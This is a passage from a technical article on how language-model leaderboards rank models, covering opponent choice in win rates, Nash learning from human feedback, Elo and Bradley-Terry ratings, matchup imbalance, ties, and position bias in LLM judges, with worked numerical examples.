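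A ranking that doesn't account for the opponent can contradict a direct comparison. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. One model gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one otherwise, for an average reward of 0.73. Another always gives the middle response, for an average of 0.69, but wins 50.5% of direct comparisons with the first.

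Direct matches among three models can also form a cycle, as with the nine numbered responses in the section on the two conditions. Munos and colleagues use the same example, which resembles a classic dice puzzle. Whichever model serves as the opponent ranks second, behind the model that beats it and ahead of the one it beats. Each choice of opponent therefore produces a different ranking, even though raters agree completely about the quality of every response.

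### Rankings on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a judge model compares each model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of using other opponents by comparing every pair among 20 models. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and they repeated part of the test with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge. The judge saw each pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting preference probabilities.

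On individual prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent 4.0% of the time when the models differed widely in quality and 8.5% of the time when they were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in both cases.

These rates overstate the problem. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they counted some patterns with ties as violations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three responses could have rewards of 0.12, 0.05 and 0. The judge's preferences would fit the model perfectly but still count as a violation, because it would prefer the first response to the last with probability 0.53 and the other two comparisons would count as ties. Without the tie band, GPT-4 Turbo's rate is between 0.25% and 2.9%. Asking it to reason before it answered made its choices depend less on the order of the responses, but raised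 the number of prompts with inconsistent preferences from 23 to 47 for three close models.

Averaging over prompts left no cycles among the 20 models. A cycle did appear with a single judgment per pair and the responses in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Even without cycles, the ranking depended on the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank against all 20 opponents, and on average 61% of the models had the same rank against any two opponents. This measure is strict because two nearly equal models that swap places both count as changed.

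Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to non-transitive preferences in the judge. They cite GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which tied with each other but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% and 68% of the time, respectively. But models A and B above also tie with each other and have different win rates against other opponents, without any inconsistency in the judge. A better judge would therefore reduce the dependence on the opponent but might not remove it.

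Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They fit Bradley-Terry ratings to the results, which in a balanced tournament rank models in the same order as their average win rates. To test this, they used the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena and measured agreement by the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

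| Method | Kendall correlation with Arena | Pairs in the opposite order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval with length correction | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin with length correction | 86.3% | 13 |

The round-robin corrected four or five pairs but required 190 matches between models instead of 19. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers fixed 18 pairs and required no new comparisons. For a test like AlpacaEval, the length correction is the better place to start.

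Newer measurements confirm that judge models have inconsistent preferences, but the rates vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles among answers to the same question at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These don't imply cycles among models. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that such inconsistency is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse in weaker judges. Some inconsistency is to be expected, since people also disagree with each other about close pairs, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes in its own review.

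### Strong, weak and middling opponents

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the opponent's effect. It used the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Of these, 500 are difficult questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics, and 250 ask for creative writing. Five judge models each compared every pair among 22 models on every prompt, making about 866,000 comparisons in all. The researchers could then rank the models by win rate against each possible opponent and compare each ranking with the one from all pairs.

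The best opponents came from the middle of the ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, ranking models by their win rate against Gemma 3 27B reversed 5 of 231 model pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set, which reversed 21. In a smaller test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the two best opponents each reversed 1 of 55 pairs, while Falcon 40B, a model from 2023, reversed 11.

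Don-Yehiya and colleagues say this happens because some comparisons reveal little. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. They call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the opponent. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini.

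The difference affects how many prompts a test needs. Suppose one of two models gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts. This requires about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the opponent and 1,370 with o3, so a test with 750 prompts is too small with either opponent.

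Noise probably does not fully explain o3's poor results. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues added prompts, rankings based on a single opponent came to agree with the human ranking about as well, on average, as the all-pairs ranking did, but the ranking based on o3 stayed far behind. One would expect this if a strong opponent favours different models, as in the example with A and B, because more prompts would then make its ranking more precise without bringing it closer to the human ranking.

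They also claim that the opponent matters as much as the judge. In their summary, the best and worst opponents differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in Kendall correlation with the human ranking, depending on the judge, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. (Their detailed results put the gap between opponents at 0.16 to 0.30.) This comparison is biased toward their claim, because the extremes of 22 opponents will tend to lie further apart than the extremes of five judges. Standard deviations, which are a fairer comparison, are 0.04 to 0.07 across opponents and about 0.07 across judges, so the two effects are at least of similar size.

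The all-pairs ranking is also an imperfect standard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, its correlation with the human ranking was 0.495, barely above the average of 0.480 for rankings based on a single opponent. As in the AlpacaEval results, using more opponents did not compensate for a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling opponent for leaderboards, and found that a pilot with ten prompts is enough to identify the least informative opponents. With up to three models, comparing all pairs takes no more judgments than using an outside opponent. They advise using a natural rival if there is one, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on. How well the rival separates other models doesn't matter then, because the question is whether the new method beats it.

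A leaderboard operator who uses a mid-strength opponent has to replace it as models improve. Win rates from before and after each replacement are measured against different opponents, so the operator has to rescore the old models before comparing them with new ones.

### Mixtures of opponents

An evaluator can use several opponents instead of one. A fixed set of opponents with stated weights passes the opponent part of prevalence-consistency, because it amounts to one composite opponent, with a member of the set drawn at random for each comparison.

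The weights given to the opponents can decide the ranking. If the strong and weak opponents in the first table have equal weight, models A and B both score 0.50. If the strong opponent has a weight of 0.7, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.35, and if it has a weight of 0.3, B leads by the same margin. The evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results and have a reason for them. For example, to estimate how often users would prefer a new assistant to the one they have now, the natural weights are the existing assistants' shares of use.

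Publishing the win rate against each opponent is better still. The score is linear in the opponent, so readers can apply their own weights without collecting new comparisons.

A model's average win rate against all other models in a pool is also a win rate against a mixture. The mixture differs slightly for each model because a model is not compared with itself, but adding a self-comparison, scored as half a win, gives every model the same mixture and leaves the ranking unchanged. The average therefore passes as long as the pool is fixed.

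On a public leaderboard, anyone who submits a model changes the pool of opponents and therefore their weights. Suppose the pool contains A, B and the two opponents with rewards of 2 and −2. A and B tie. If the developer of the strong opponent submits a second model that behaves identically, A's average win rate against the others becomes 0.47 and B's becomes 0.40.

Xu and colleagues propose a tournament with fewer matches, in which the opponents depend on the model being scored. A new model first meets a random opponent, then the models whose current ratings are closest to its own. In a pool of 20, this takes about five matches instead of 19, and the resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost exactly as well as those from the full round-robin. But the raw win rates are not comparable, because models tend to meet opponents of similar strength. Xu and colleagues correct for this with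 fitted ratings, so their ranking, unlike a plain average, depends on the Bradley-Terry model.

### Opponents chosen to beat the model

Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues introduced, takes the dependence on the model to its limit. It looks for the model

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the ordinary win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$. For each candidate $\pi$, the minimum is the win rate against whichever opponent does best against it. This defines a game between two players who each choose a model. When both choose $\pi^*$ they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by switching.

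Munos and colleagues use this worst-case win rate as a training objective, but an evaluator could also use it as a score. No model can score above one half, because the opponent could be an identical copy, and the minimax theorem guarantees that some model reaches one half. That model is the von Neumann winner listed in the first section.

The worst-case win rate fails prevalence-consistency. Munos and colleagues describe three raters who each rank three responses consistently, but whose combined preferences form a cycle. Two of the raters prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. A model that always gives any one of the three responses has a worst-case win rate of 1/3. A model that gives each response equally often wins half the time against any opponent, so it scores 1/2. Prevalence-consistency requires this mixture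 to score 1/3, the same as each single-response model.

The failure is in the part about the model's responses. The part about the opponent does not apply, because the evaluator no longer supplies one. A mixture of models never scores below the average score of the models in it, and it scores above that average when no single opponent is the worst one for all those models.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the hardest opponent for every model is the one that always gives the response with the highest reward. The worst-case win rate is then an ordinary win rate against a fixed opponent and meets both conditions. However, that opponent is as strong as possible, so the score has the same weaknesses that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with o3.

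Another way to restore linearity is to find the equilibrium model once and use it as a fixed opponent for every model. The resulting score is prevalence-consistent but often uninformative. In the example with three raters, every response wins half the time against the equilibrium model, so all models tie. Any two models also tie if they give only responses that the equilibrium model gives.

Munos and colleagues see the departure from averaging as an advantage when raters disagree. In a variant of the example, three groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the raters, and their combined preferences again form a cycle. A model trained to maximize a fitted reward always gives the same response, and a small change in group sizes can switch it to another. The equilibrium model gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and these frequencies change gradually with the group sizes. This is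 a good reason to train for the equilibrium if a developer wants to serve all three groups. It is a weaker reason to score models this way, because each user still sees one response, chosen at random rather than matched to that user's preferences.

An evaluator cannot search all possible opponents but can easily compute the worst case within a pool. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and published the win rates between all 14 versions, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The version trained by standard RLHF beat the starting model in 99.0% of comparisons, the highest rate of any version. One of the versions trained with their method beat the starting model in 98.2%, a difference that may well be noise, but it beat the RLHF version in 59.8% of direct comparisons.

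That version won at least 53% of the time against each of the other 13, while the RLHF version's lowest win rate was 40%. An evaluator who had used only the starting model as the opponent would have ranked the RLHF version first. Munos and colleagues caution that the two methods used different learned models of preference, so the comparison does not show that one training method is better. The lowest win rate within a pool is also only an upper limit on the true lowest win rate, because a model outside the pool might do better against the apparent winner. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a more stable training method for finding the equilibrium, which could produce stronger opponents for such a test.

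## Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings on leaderboards

A leaderboard with 100 models has 4,950 possible pairs, and its operator rarely compares them all equally often. Some models meet mostly strong opponents and others mostly weak ones, so their raw win rates aren't comparable. Many leaderboards therefore publish ratings, which adjust for the strength of each model's opponents. The adjustment assumes that one number per model is enough to account for every comparison. When that is false, the ranking can depend on how often each pair of models meets, called the matchup distribution.

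### Fitting one number per model

Leaderboards apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole models, rather than to responses to a single prompt as in the first section. Model $i$ has a rating $\theta_i$, and its predicted chance of beating model $j$ is $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ for every prompt.

The input is a list of comparisons, each with two models and an outcome $o$, which is 1 if model $i$ won and 0 if model $j$ won. The operator chooses the ratings that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which means maximizing the log-likelihood

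$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\, o \log \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) + (1-o) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big) \big]$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each rating is zero. Let $q_{ij}$ be proportional to the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the share of them that $i$ won. The derivatives then give one equation per model, known in statistics as a score equation:

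$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,\big(P_{ij} - \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big) = 0$$

In words, each model's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number.

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, B wins 60 of 100 with C, and A and C are never compared. If C has a rating of 0, the Bradley-Terry fit gives B 0.41 and A 1.50. It predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, because it multiplies A's odds against B (3 to 1) by B's odds against C (1.5 to 1).

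As with rewards, only differences between ratings matter, so the operator has to fix one rating or the average. A model that has won every comparison has no finite best-fitting rating. Kargi and Salinas (2026) avoid this in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* by subtracting a small multiple of the squared ratings from the log-likelihood.

### Elo updates and the rating scale

The Elo system processes comparisons one at a time. Before each comparison it predicts $p = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, and afterwards it changes both ratings:

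$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(o - p), \qquad \theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,(o - p)$$

The step size $\eta$ limits how far one result can move a rating. Published ratings are usually on a larger scale, equal to $\theta$ times $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, plus a constant such as 1,500. A lead of $D$ points then corresponds to a predicted win probability of $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$:

| Rating lead | Predicted win probability |
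|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A 10-point lead is so small that an evaluator would need about 4,800 direct comparisons before the predicted win rate differed from one half by two standard errors.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives common step sizes that let a single result change a rating by at most 10 to 40 points. With a limit of 20, a model rated 100 points above its opponent gains 7 points for a win and drops 13 for a loss.

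Elo ratings also depend on the order of the comparisons. If two models start level and each beats the other once, the one that won second finishes about one point ahead. Giving recent results more weight suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but the strength of a fixed version of a language model does not. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once removes the dependence on order.

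Tang and colleagues point out that each Elo update is a step of gradient descent on the loss for one comparison. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the ratings approach the maximum-likelihood fit as comparisons accumulate. The results below about this fit therefore also apply to Elo in the long run.

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings have meaning only within the set of comparisons that produced them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that ratings from different judges do not share one numerical scale.

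### When ratings give the same order as win rates

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the pooled preferences exactly, the choice of matchups affects only the precision of the ratings. With enough data, the fit recovers the true rating differences from any set of matchups that connects all the models. A separate condition guarantees a sensible ranking even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

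The condition is that the matchup distribution has product form, $q_{ij} = q_i q_j$. This is what an operator gets by drawing the two models independently, with popular models drawn more often if desired. Substituting into the score equation and dividing by $q_i$ gives

$$\sum_j q_j P_{ij} = \sum_j q_j\, \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The left side is model $i$'s average win rate against the pool, and the right side is $f(\theta_i)$, where $f(t) = \sum_j q_j\, \sigma(t - \theta_j)$. Because $f$ is the same for every model and always increases, a model with a higher average win rate must have a higher rating. Tang and colleagues use this argument for their Theorem 2 and treat equal matchups as a special case.

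In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) run every forecasting model on the same tasks, so each pair of models has the same number of comparisons. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data orders the models by average win rate, by subtracting one model's score equation from another's. They also show that a model's average win rate among $M$ models equals $1 - (\bar r - 1)/(M - 1)$, where $\bar r$ is its average rank, so averaging the ranks produces the same order. The leader of their 21 models won 91.4% of its comparisons, which means an average rank of 2.7.

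The sums in the product-form proof include each model's comparison with itself, counted as half a win. Real leaderboards omit these comparisons, which doesn't change the fit but can change the order of the raw win rates when the $q_i$ are unequal. For example, suppose A–B, A–C and B–C matchups occur in the ratio 8:8:1, which is product form apart from the missing self-comparisons. If A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 99%, A has the higher raw win rate (55.5%, against 54.6% for B), but the fit ranks B first by about 21 points. This disagreement cannot occur when all pairs are compared equally often.

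Even when the order agrees with win rates, the ratings are not prevalence-consistent. Against a single opponent, a rating difference is the log odds of the overall win rate, and log odds fail that condition, as the section on the two conditions explained. Users therefore should not average ratings as if they were win rates.

### How matchups can decide the ranking

Ratings can diverge from balanced win rates even when there are only three equally common prompt types. On the first type the models rank A, B, C, on the second B, C, A, and on the third C, A, B. On each type, the higher-ranked model wins 90% of the time. A ranks above B on two of the three types, so its overall chance of beating B is $(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3$, or about 63%. By the same calculation, B beats C 63% of the time and C beats A 63% of the time.

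If each pair is compared equally often, every model wins half its comparisons and all three ratings are equal. If 80% of matchups are instead between A and B, and 10% are between each of the other pairs, the score equations give A a rating of 0.22, C a rating of 0 and B a rating of −0.22. A is then 0.45 log-odds, or 77 Elo points, above B, and C ranks second even though B beats C 63% of the time.

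| Matchup | Share of comparisons | Actual win rate of the first model | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 63% | 61% |
| B against C | 10% | 63% | 44% |
| C against A | 10% | 63% | 44% |

The fit closely matches the common comparison but predicts the wrong winner in both rare ones. B would rank first if B against C were the common matchup, and C would rank first if C against A were the common one. The raters and prompts are the same in all three cases, so the change in the top rank comes entirely from how often each pair is compared. More comparisons in the same proportions would make the ranking look more certain without changing it.

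This kind of failure can occur without cycles. Tang and colleagues constructed five players with a clear order from 1 to 5, in which a higher-ranked player does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Player 2 would win 60% of comparisons with player 3, but the only matchups are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 3 against 5 and 4 against 5. Player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time, while player 2 beats player 4 only 70% of the time and player 4 barely beats player 5. The fitted ratings for players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0, which imply that player 3 would win 98% of comparisons with player 2.

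Confidence intervals may not reveal the problem. Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games and computed intervals with Chatbot Arena's bootstrap procedure, which repeatedly resamples the recorded comparisons and refits the ratings. They report that players could be ranked in the wrong order even when their intervals were clearly separated. Resampling measures the noise in the outcomes, but every resample has roughly the same unbalanced matchups.

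An operator can sometimes correct the imbalance by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its pair's frequency. In the three-model example, this restores the tie. But the correction needs data on every pair, and six of the ten pairs in the five-player example have none. When a pair has only a few comparisons, the large weights also magnify their noise. It is better to schedule a minimum number of comparisons for each pair from the start.

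Balanced matchups ensure that ratings agree with average win rates, but they don't ensure agreement with majority preferences. As with the fitted rewards earlier, a model can rank first because it beats one rival by a large margin, even if most raters prefer another model to it.

### One rating for several kinds of prompt

A single rating can also misstate win rates when all categories of prompt agree on the order. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, explain why. If the Bradley-Terry model holds within each category $k$, with weight $w_k$ and rating difference $z_k$, the overall win rate is

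$$\sum_k w_k\, \sigma(z_k)$$

A weighted average of logistic functions is not generally a logistic function, so there may be no set of overall ratings whose differences reproduce these win rates for every pair.

Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are creative writing. Models X, Y and Z have Bradley-Terry ratings of 4, 2 and 0 in mathematics but are equal in writing. X beats Y 88% of the time in mathematics and 50% in writing, so its overall win rate is 69%. Y beats Z at the same rate. A single set of ratings that matched both overall win rates would put X 139 Elo points above Y and Y 139 above Z, which predicts that X beats Z 83% of the time. X actually beats Z 74% of the time, because it wins nearly all of the mathematics comparisons but only half of the writing ones.

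When each pair is compared equally often, the best fit predicts a 65% win rate for X against Y and for Y against Z, and 78% for X against Z. The order is correct, but the predicted probabilities are not, and more data would not fix them.

Real models have different strengths too. Raman and colleagues analyzed public category ratings from LM Arena (also called Chatbot Arena) after removing each developer's overall strength and each category's average level. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, a relative strength or weakness persisted in every quarter. For instance, Cohere's models were consistently better at creative writing than expected from their overall strength. Most of the other differences fluctuated around zero, so the models' relative ratings are mostly, but not completely, consistent across categories.

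Publishing separate ratings for each category reduces the problem. The operator can also predict win rates from each category's ratings and average them, weighting each category by how often its prompts occur. If the category models are accurate, this average is an ordinary win rate, but a fit to the pooled comparisons cannot guarantee one.

### When a better average score loses

Another objection is that even perfectly balanced comparisons record only which result was better, not by how much. In *AnyRank*, a method for ranking robot control programs (called policies), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give an example with three policies. Each trial receives a score from 0 to 1 for progress on a task. One policy is equally likely to score 0.8 or 0.9. The other two score 1 if they complete the task and 0 otherwise. One succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%.

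The policy that succeeds 70% of the time beats the steady one whenever it succeeds. It also beats the weaker policy 70% of the time if ties count as half. With equal matchups, the results are as follows:

| Policy | Average score | Average win rate | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.85 | 50% | 0 |
| Succeeds 70% of the time | 0.70 | 70% | +100 |
| Succeeds 30% of the time | 0.30 | 30% | −100 |

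The steady policy has the highest average score but comes second by rating, and more data does not change this. This happens because each comparison counts a lead of 0.1 as much as a lead of 0.9. The Bradley-Terry fit isn't responsible, since the average win rate gives the same order.

The right ranking depends on what the scores mean. If 0.85 means the robot almost finishes the job and a person does the rest, the steady policy may be the better purchase. If an unfinished job is useless, the policy that fully succeeds 70% of the time is better. An evaluator with a meaningful absolute score should average it instead of converting it to wins and losses, but open-ended text often has no such score.

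Badithela and colleagues also examined RoboArena, where people compare robot policies on real hardware and record each policy's progress. On a subset of four policies, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranked one with an average progress of 0.40 above another with 0.46. Their statistical test, which used all the available progress scores, put the two in the opposite order, with at most a 10% chance of any error in its ranking. They therefore call the Bradley-Terry order incorrect, which assumes that progress is the right standard. The people comparing the policies may have cared about something else, such as smooth movement.

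Fitting ratings always produces a complete order, even when there are too few comparisons to support one. In their list of 15 policies, for example, one ranked fourth after only eight comparisons. Its rating was 0.43, with a reported uncertainty of ±0.74, a range that included the ratings of every other policy except the first and the last.

### Unequal opponents and sparse data

The best argument for ratings is that raw win rates are often worse. Suppose one model wins half its comparisons against opponents rated 1,600, and another wins 60% against opponents rated 1,300. Raw win rates would rank the second model higher. A Bradley-Terry fit rates them at 1,600 and about 1,370, and predicts that the first would win 79% of direct comparisons.

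In Chatbot Arena data on 129 models, Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of paired models, so strong models tended to meet other strong models. The matchups therefore do not have product form, and raw win rates would understate the strength of the best models because they faced harder opponents.

Ratings also make good use of limited data. A new model with 500 comparisons spread over 128 opponents has about four against each, and a win rate from four comparisons can have a standard error of 25 percentage points. But if the opponents' ratings are already well known and most of the comparisons are close, the new model's rating has a standard error of only about 16 Elo points.

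Tang and colleagues tested this advantage by predicting each result from the results before it. They scored the predictions by log loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the actual outcome, counting a draw as half a win and half a loss. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. They compared Elo with two more flexible systems. One gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and the other estimates a separate win rate for each pair, starting from five wins each.

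| Data | Comparisons per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

With few comparisons per player, Elo predicts much better than separate win rates because its simplicity keeps it from fitting noise. Tang and colleagues support this with a bound that holds even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. With suitable step sizes, Elo's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed ratings by at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, where $N$ is the number of players and $T$ the number of comparisons. The bound does not guarantee that the best fixed ratings predict well.

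Chatbot Arena has enough data for the flexible systems to work well, so sparsity can't explain the result there. Even the best fit with several numbers per model was barely better than the best fit with one. A single rating therefore approximates the average pattern in these data well, even though models have different strengths on different prompts.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless statistically rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their datasets. For Chatbot Arena, their original test did not reject it, but a second test designed for denser data did ($p = 0.001$), as did a further check that allowed matchups to depend on earlier results. With about 1.5 million comparisons, a test can detect departures too small to matter for prediction, so the rejection alone is not a good reason to abandon ratings.

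Predictive accuracy is also a limited defence of the ranking, because it weights each matchup by how often it occurs in the data. In the five-player example, the ratings are as accurate as possible on every matchup that occurs, yet they put players 2 and 3 in the wrong order. A leaderboard could check its ranking better by reporting prediction errors separately for rare pairs, or by collecting a test set in which every pair meets equally often.

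### Ratings on Chatbot Arena

The word "Elo" on a leaderboard often refers only to the rating scale. According to Kargi and Salinas, leaderboards based on human votes usually fit a Bradley-Terry model to wins, losses and ties, then convert the results to Elo points. They follow the 2024 Chatbot Arena paper in counting each tie as half a win for each side.

By September 2026, the arena's public rating data covered 422 models from 59 organizations, according to Raman and colleagues. Each snapshot contains ratings in 28 categories, vote counts, and estimated variances. Users can see whether a model's position depends on the kind of prompt and how much sampling noise its rating contains. The variances do not cover errors from how models are paired or from the assumption that a single number can describe a model's quality.

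Such errors matter more as models get closer in rating. Raman and colleagues found that the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model, averaged over categories, fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. A 20-point distortion would hardly affect a comparison between models 200 points apart, but it can easily reverse the order of two models 10 points apart. When two models are close, comparing them directly on the prompts that matter is more informative than a small difference in rating.

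## Preference labels

Win rates and ratings can reflect only the preferences in their data. The proof of Proposition 3.3 treats the preference probabilities as fixed inputs, so it still holds if a language model supplies the labels instead of people, or if the evaluator deletes some labels before averaging, but it then applies to a different set of preferences. The evaluator therefore has to check that the labels represent the people whose preferences matter.

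### Ties

The label in Zhang and Ranganath's framework is either 0 or 1, so an evaluator whose raters can declare a tie has to convert the ties or drop them. Suppose models A and B face the same opponent:

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score with half credit for ties | Score with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

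B beats the opponent by more if a tie counts as half a win, and A does if the evaluator drops ties. Both models beat the opponent under either rule, because a model's score is above one half exactly when its wins outnumber its losses.

Counting a tie as half a win is compatible with the theorem. The score is still an average over all the comparisons, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so the score of a mixture is still the same mixture of the separate scores. The preference probability becomes the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. One half is a convention, but it is the only value that makes the two competitors' scores always add up to 1. A would overtake B if a tie counted for more than 0.58.

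Dropping ties breaks prevalence-consistency. Let $t(x)$ be the share of ties on prompt $x$ and $w(x)$ the share of wins among the other comparisons. The score is then

$$\frac{\sum_x p(x)\,(1-t(x))\,w(x)}{\sum_x p(x)\,(1-t(x))}$$

so each prompt's weight is its frequency multiplied by its share of decisive comparisons. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, a model wins 40% of the time and never ties. On the second, it wins 9% of the time, loses 1% and ties 90%. The separate scores without ties are 0.40 and 0.90, so prevalence-consistency requires 0.65 overall. With 100 comparisons on each prompt, the pooled data contain 49 wins in 110 decisive comparisons, a score of 0.45. The second prompt supplies half the comparisons but gets only 9% of the weight.

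Averaging the two separate scores would restore the prompt weights, but the same problem would remain among the responses to each prompt. Tie rates also differ between models, so dropping ties can result in two models being scored on different prompt distributions.

Draws are common enough that dropping them can change how much weight different prompts get. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that in three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, 30–40% were draws. They had GPT-4.1 grade the prompts of 3,000 comparisons and found that draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of votes on other prompts are draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts are, and dropping draws reduces the weight of the easiest prompts relative to the others by a fifth.

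Their main finding is still evidence against giving draws half credit in ratings. When they left ratings unchanged after a draw, predictions of later votes, including draws, improved by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. Removing the same number of votes at random had no such effect. Draws were also hardly more common between models with similar ratings, which suggests that a draw reveals more about the prompt than about the models. This is a good reason to ignore draws when predicting votes, but a weaker reason to drop them from a win rate, which should reflect how often people prefer a model's responses on all prompts, including the easy ones.

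Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a stronger link between ties and closeness. Among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11% overall and 21% for pairs whose win rates were within 10 points of one half. If tie rates are the same for all models, the two rules rank them identically, because half credit shrinks every score towards one half by the same factor. When the rates differ as much as they do for A and B, an evaluator should publish the shares of wins, losses and ties so that readers can compute either score.

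### Verdicts that change with response order

A judge model may prefer a response partly because it appears first or second. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) always put the reference answer first in its main experiment, and acknowledges that a position preference would therefore not average out. For example, if a judge picks the first response regardless of quality on 20% of comparisons, a model that deserves a 60% win rate scores 48% when its responses always come second and 58% when the order is random.

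*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the two influences by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The judge gives a verdict from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If $q$ is its preference for the candidate's response and $b$ its preference for the first position, then

$$v_{\text{forward}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{reversed}} = -q + b$$

The preference between responses, $q$, is half the difference between the verdicts, and the position bias, $b$, is half their sum. With DeepSeek as judge, $q$ averaged −0.52 and $b$ averaged −0.33, so the bias towards the second position was more than half as strong as the preference for the opponent's responses. The calculation assumes that the two effects are additive and that the steps between verdicts are equal, which is doubtful near the ends of the scale.

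Small and older judges often reverse their verdicts when the order of a pair is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the rate was 32% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% for MiniMax models. Some reversals are random and would also occur if the judge saw the same order twice. After allowing for these, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that changing the order altered 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but only 1% to 6% for five judges from 2026.

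Evaluators handle the remaining disagreements in different ways. *LaoBench* (2025), a set of tests in the Lao language, averages the outcomes from the two orders. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) records a tie unless both orders favour the same model. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the two rules give the same score. If a model wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it 0.75 and the second rule gives it 0.50, so averaging keeps more of the judge's preference.

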